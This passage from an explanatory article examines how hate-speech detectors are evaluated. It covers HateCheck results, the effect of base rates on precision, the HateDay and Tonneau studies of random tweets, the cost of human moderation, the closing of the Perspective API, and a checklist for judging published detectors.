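| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

All four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, despite the evidence that detectors overreact to it. Röttger and colleagues had trained the BERT models to separate hate speech from everything else, including offensive tweets, so most of the swearing in Davidson and colleagues' data carried the label "not hateful". The models relied on other words instead. The one trained on that data flagged about four in five sentences like "We are a group of [group]".

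SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it flagged hardly anything, and it missed 91% of the hateful cases. Results on harmless cases therefore need to be read alongside results on hateful ones. Overall accuracy is also misleading here. Since 69% of the cases are hateful, a program that flagged every case would be right 69% of the time, compared with 63% and 60% for the two BERT models. Both models had a macro F1 of about 0.70 on held-out tweets from their own datasets, which gave little sign of these problems.

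Newer models do far better. Wang and Song's four language models all scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 calculated from the table's first two rows. The test cases have been public for years, so some newer models may have been trained on them. Röttger and colleagues also warn that passing a test rules out one particular weakness but does not establish general ability. Their cases are English messages averaging nine words, with no surrounding conversation.

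### What happens to precision when hate is rare

No ordinary sample of tweets is 69% hateful. Suppose an invented detector finds 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Its precision depends on the base rate:

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *r* is recall, *b* is the share of tweets that are hateful, and *f* is the share of non-hateful tweets that the detector flags. The table applies the formula to 100,000 tweets.

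| Share of tweets that are hateful | Hateful tweets found | Other tweets flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,000 | 1,600 | 91% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1,900 | 68% | 0.73 |
| 0.29% | 232 | 1,994 | 10% | 0.18 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. To keep a precision of 91% at the lowest base rate, it could wrongly flag only about 23 of the 99,710 other tweets. Most test sets are much too small to measure an error rate that low. A detector with that rate would usually make no such errors on 1,000 harmless tweets.

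The calculation may be too pessimistic, because the 2% error rate would probably be lower on random tweets. Harmless tweets in a dataset built from search terms often contain slurs or touch on sensitive topics, while a random harmless tweet is more likely to be about something mundane, such as a meal. Only a test on random tweets can establish the real error rate.

### A representative day of tweets

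*HateDay* compares detectors on HateCheck, on existing academic datasets and on random tweets from 21 September 2022. It scores them by average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Across models and languages, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

The paper concludes that the usual tests greatly overestimate performance, which is right for anyone planning to act on a detector's output. But much of the drop in average precision comes from the lower base rate. A detector that ranks tweets at random has an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, which is about 69% on HateCheck and 0.4% on the random English tweets. Perspective's 10.1% on those tweets is poor, but around 25 times better than chance.

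The base rate cannot explain all the failures. Hate based on politics or gender was overrepresented among the missed tweets in most samples. Detectors did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people attacked on Twitter (*r* = 0.76 across 12 languages and countries), while the amount of labelled data made no significant difference. With only 12 data points, this result is suggestive, but it is a reason to check which groups a dataset's hateful tweets attack before labelling more tweets.

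Tonneau and colleagues later drew 540,000 tweets from the same day and found that an average of 0.29% were hateful, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. The base rate depends on the definition of hate as well as on the platform. *HateDay* had reported 0.7% across its languages and countries, probably because it counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", which made up 66% of the hate it found in German. The later study followed Twitter's policy, which did not protect political parties.

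No detector that Tonneau and colleagues tested combined high precision with high recall. Perspective was the best of the trained classifiers in all eight languages, but its average precision ranged from 0.02 in Turkish, which it does not officially support, to 0.31 in French. When given a written definition of hate speech and no labelled training tweets, GPT-5.1 found much of the hate, but with very low precision.

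Some of GPT-5.1's false positives may be due to its prompt, which told it to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, whereas the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. Tonneau and colleagues tried only one prompt, and Reiter and colleagues' experiments suggest that another could have given quite different results. GPT-5.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026. The study is good evidence that a low base rate makes fully automatic moderation difficult, but weak evidence of how well today's strongest models would perform.

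The three annotators showed moderate agreement on whether tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.50. The study's first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. In one analysis of 423 tweets with a final label of "hateful", all three annotators had chosen that label for only 103, and just one had chosen it for 169. A detector's score on this sample therefore partly measures its agreement with a single researcher.

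The 30,000 random English tweets also included only 58 hateful ones. If a detector found half of them, the margin of error on its recall would be about 13 percentage points either way, too large to tell two fairly similar detectors apart.

### Ranking tweets for human review

A detector with poor precision can still be useful for deciding which tweets people should read first. Tonneau and colleagues found half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. At the average base rate, a sample of 100,000 tweets would then have roughly 145 hateful ones among the 3,200 with the highest scores. A moderator reading those 3,200 would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 345 when reading at random.

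Automatically removing all 3,200 tweets would take down more than 3,000 that were not hateful. If a person makes each decision, they spend time reading those tweets but can leave them up. The ranking then only has to concentrate the hateful tweets near the top, which is much easier than finding a score above which nearly every tweet is hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated this arrangement. They ranked tweets by

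hate score × log(1 + early engagement),

where early engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. Each moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read every tweet, so one moderator's daily work covered about 267 tweets. Using the staffing that X reported in 2023, and assuming that 31% of moderation work concerned hate speech, they estimated that review would prevent 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. This average covers six languages. The benefit was substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

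They then calculated what it would take to do better across all eight languages. Costs are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | Readers per tweet | Moderators | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

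Preventing engagement with hateful tweets is cheaper than finding every one, because two thirds of them got no engagement in the first ten minutes and 11% got four fifths of all the engagement. With three people reading each tweet, preventing 80% of engagement would cost 1.3% of revenue in English and about $21 million in German. The maximum fines were 10% of global turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act and €50 million under the German law then in force. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

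That conclusion is reasonable for English and German but less so for Arabic and Turkish, where detectors rank tweets poorly. Two assumptions in the simulation also favour the conclusion. The first is that early engagement predicts later engagement perfectly, since the simulation uses the same ten-minute count to rank tweets and to measure the engagement prevented. A tweet that nobody has reacted to after ten minutes scores zero, however hateful it is, and would be missed if it spread later. The second is that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, although the study's own annotators often disagreed. However, platforms probably use fewer than three readers per tweet, and the costs in the one-reader rows are a third as high.

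### Mistakes that text-only labels cannot reveal

Tonneau and colleagues showed annotators only the text of each tweet, but about 57% of the random tweets in the eight languages were replies. The study therefore cannot measure the false positives or false negatives caused by missing context.

Such errors could matter even if they are rare. Annotators who saw only the text would find 290 hateful tweets in 100,000. If one in every 1,000 harmless-looking replies were hateful in context, there would be another 57, or a fifth more. That rate is only an assumption, and other tweets would lose the hateful label once annotators saw the conversation. *HateDay* mentions many high-scoring replies that might be hateful but could not be judged on their own, such as "illegal migrants, they say it themselves".

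A team could measure the problem by showing annotators the conversations around two groups of replies from the sample, those with high scores and a random selection of the rest. It could then run the fair test of context from the previous section on tweets not chosen for their vocabulary. But many of the parent tweets from 2022 will have disappeared, so this would work better with a new sample.

### When Perspective closes

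Jigsaw is closing Perspective after December 31, 2026, saying that AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool. It will not directly help users move to another service. From January 2027, nobody will be able to score new tweets with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues counted 83 papers that tested Perspective as a baseline and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

The closure directly affects the ranking result, which came from Perspective's scores. Tonneau and colleagues published those scores, so other researchers can check the calculation, but they cannot repeat it with Perspective on tweets from another day.

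Comparisons of Perspective scores over time were unreliable even while the service was running, because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Perspective scores published without the date of the query are therefore hard to compare with other results.

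Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers keep a common reference. Researchers can compare a new detector with Perspective on those texts, but they can no longer change a word, add a parent tweet or swap one group's name for another and see how the score changes. The release contains record IDs and scores but not the texts, so for datasets that consist of tweet IDs, some scores will belong to tweets that nobody can read any more.

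The replacements have drawbacks too. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public data, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the underlying model can change without notice, as Perspective's did. The trained parameters of an open-weight model such as ShieldGemma are public, so researchers can keep a copy and rerun it years later. They also need to publish the exact policy they gave it, since its scores depend on that wording. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers for new projects, and human labels for new evaluations where possible.

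### A checklist for a published detector

1. What definition did the annotators apply, and could they see the conversation?
2. Did the researchers split the data before any other processing, and keep each author, each conversation and all copies of a tweet on one side of the split?
3. What are precision and recall on the abusive class, and how many abusive tweets are they based on?
4. What share of the test set is abusive? If the detector will meet less abuse than that, recalculate its precision with the formula above.
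5. Does the test set include tweets that divided annotators, and if the detector predicts shares of opinion, do the researchers score it against soft labels?
6. How does it do on tweets that someone collected in a different way, preferably a random sample?
7. How often does it flag counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and African American English, and how much abuse without slurs does it miss?
8. If the researchers say that context helps, did they compare models with and without it on the same labels?
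9. Do they give the model version, prompt, threshold and test date, and will anyone else be able to run the detector in three years?
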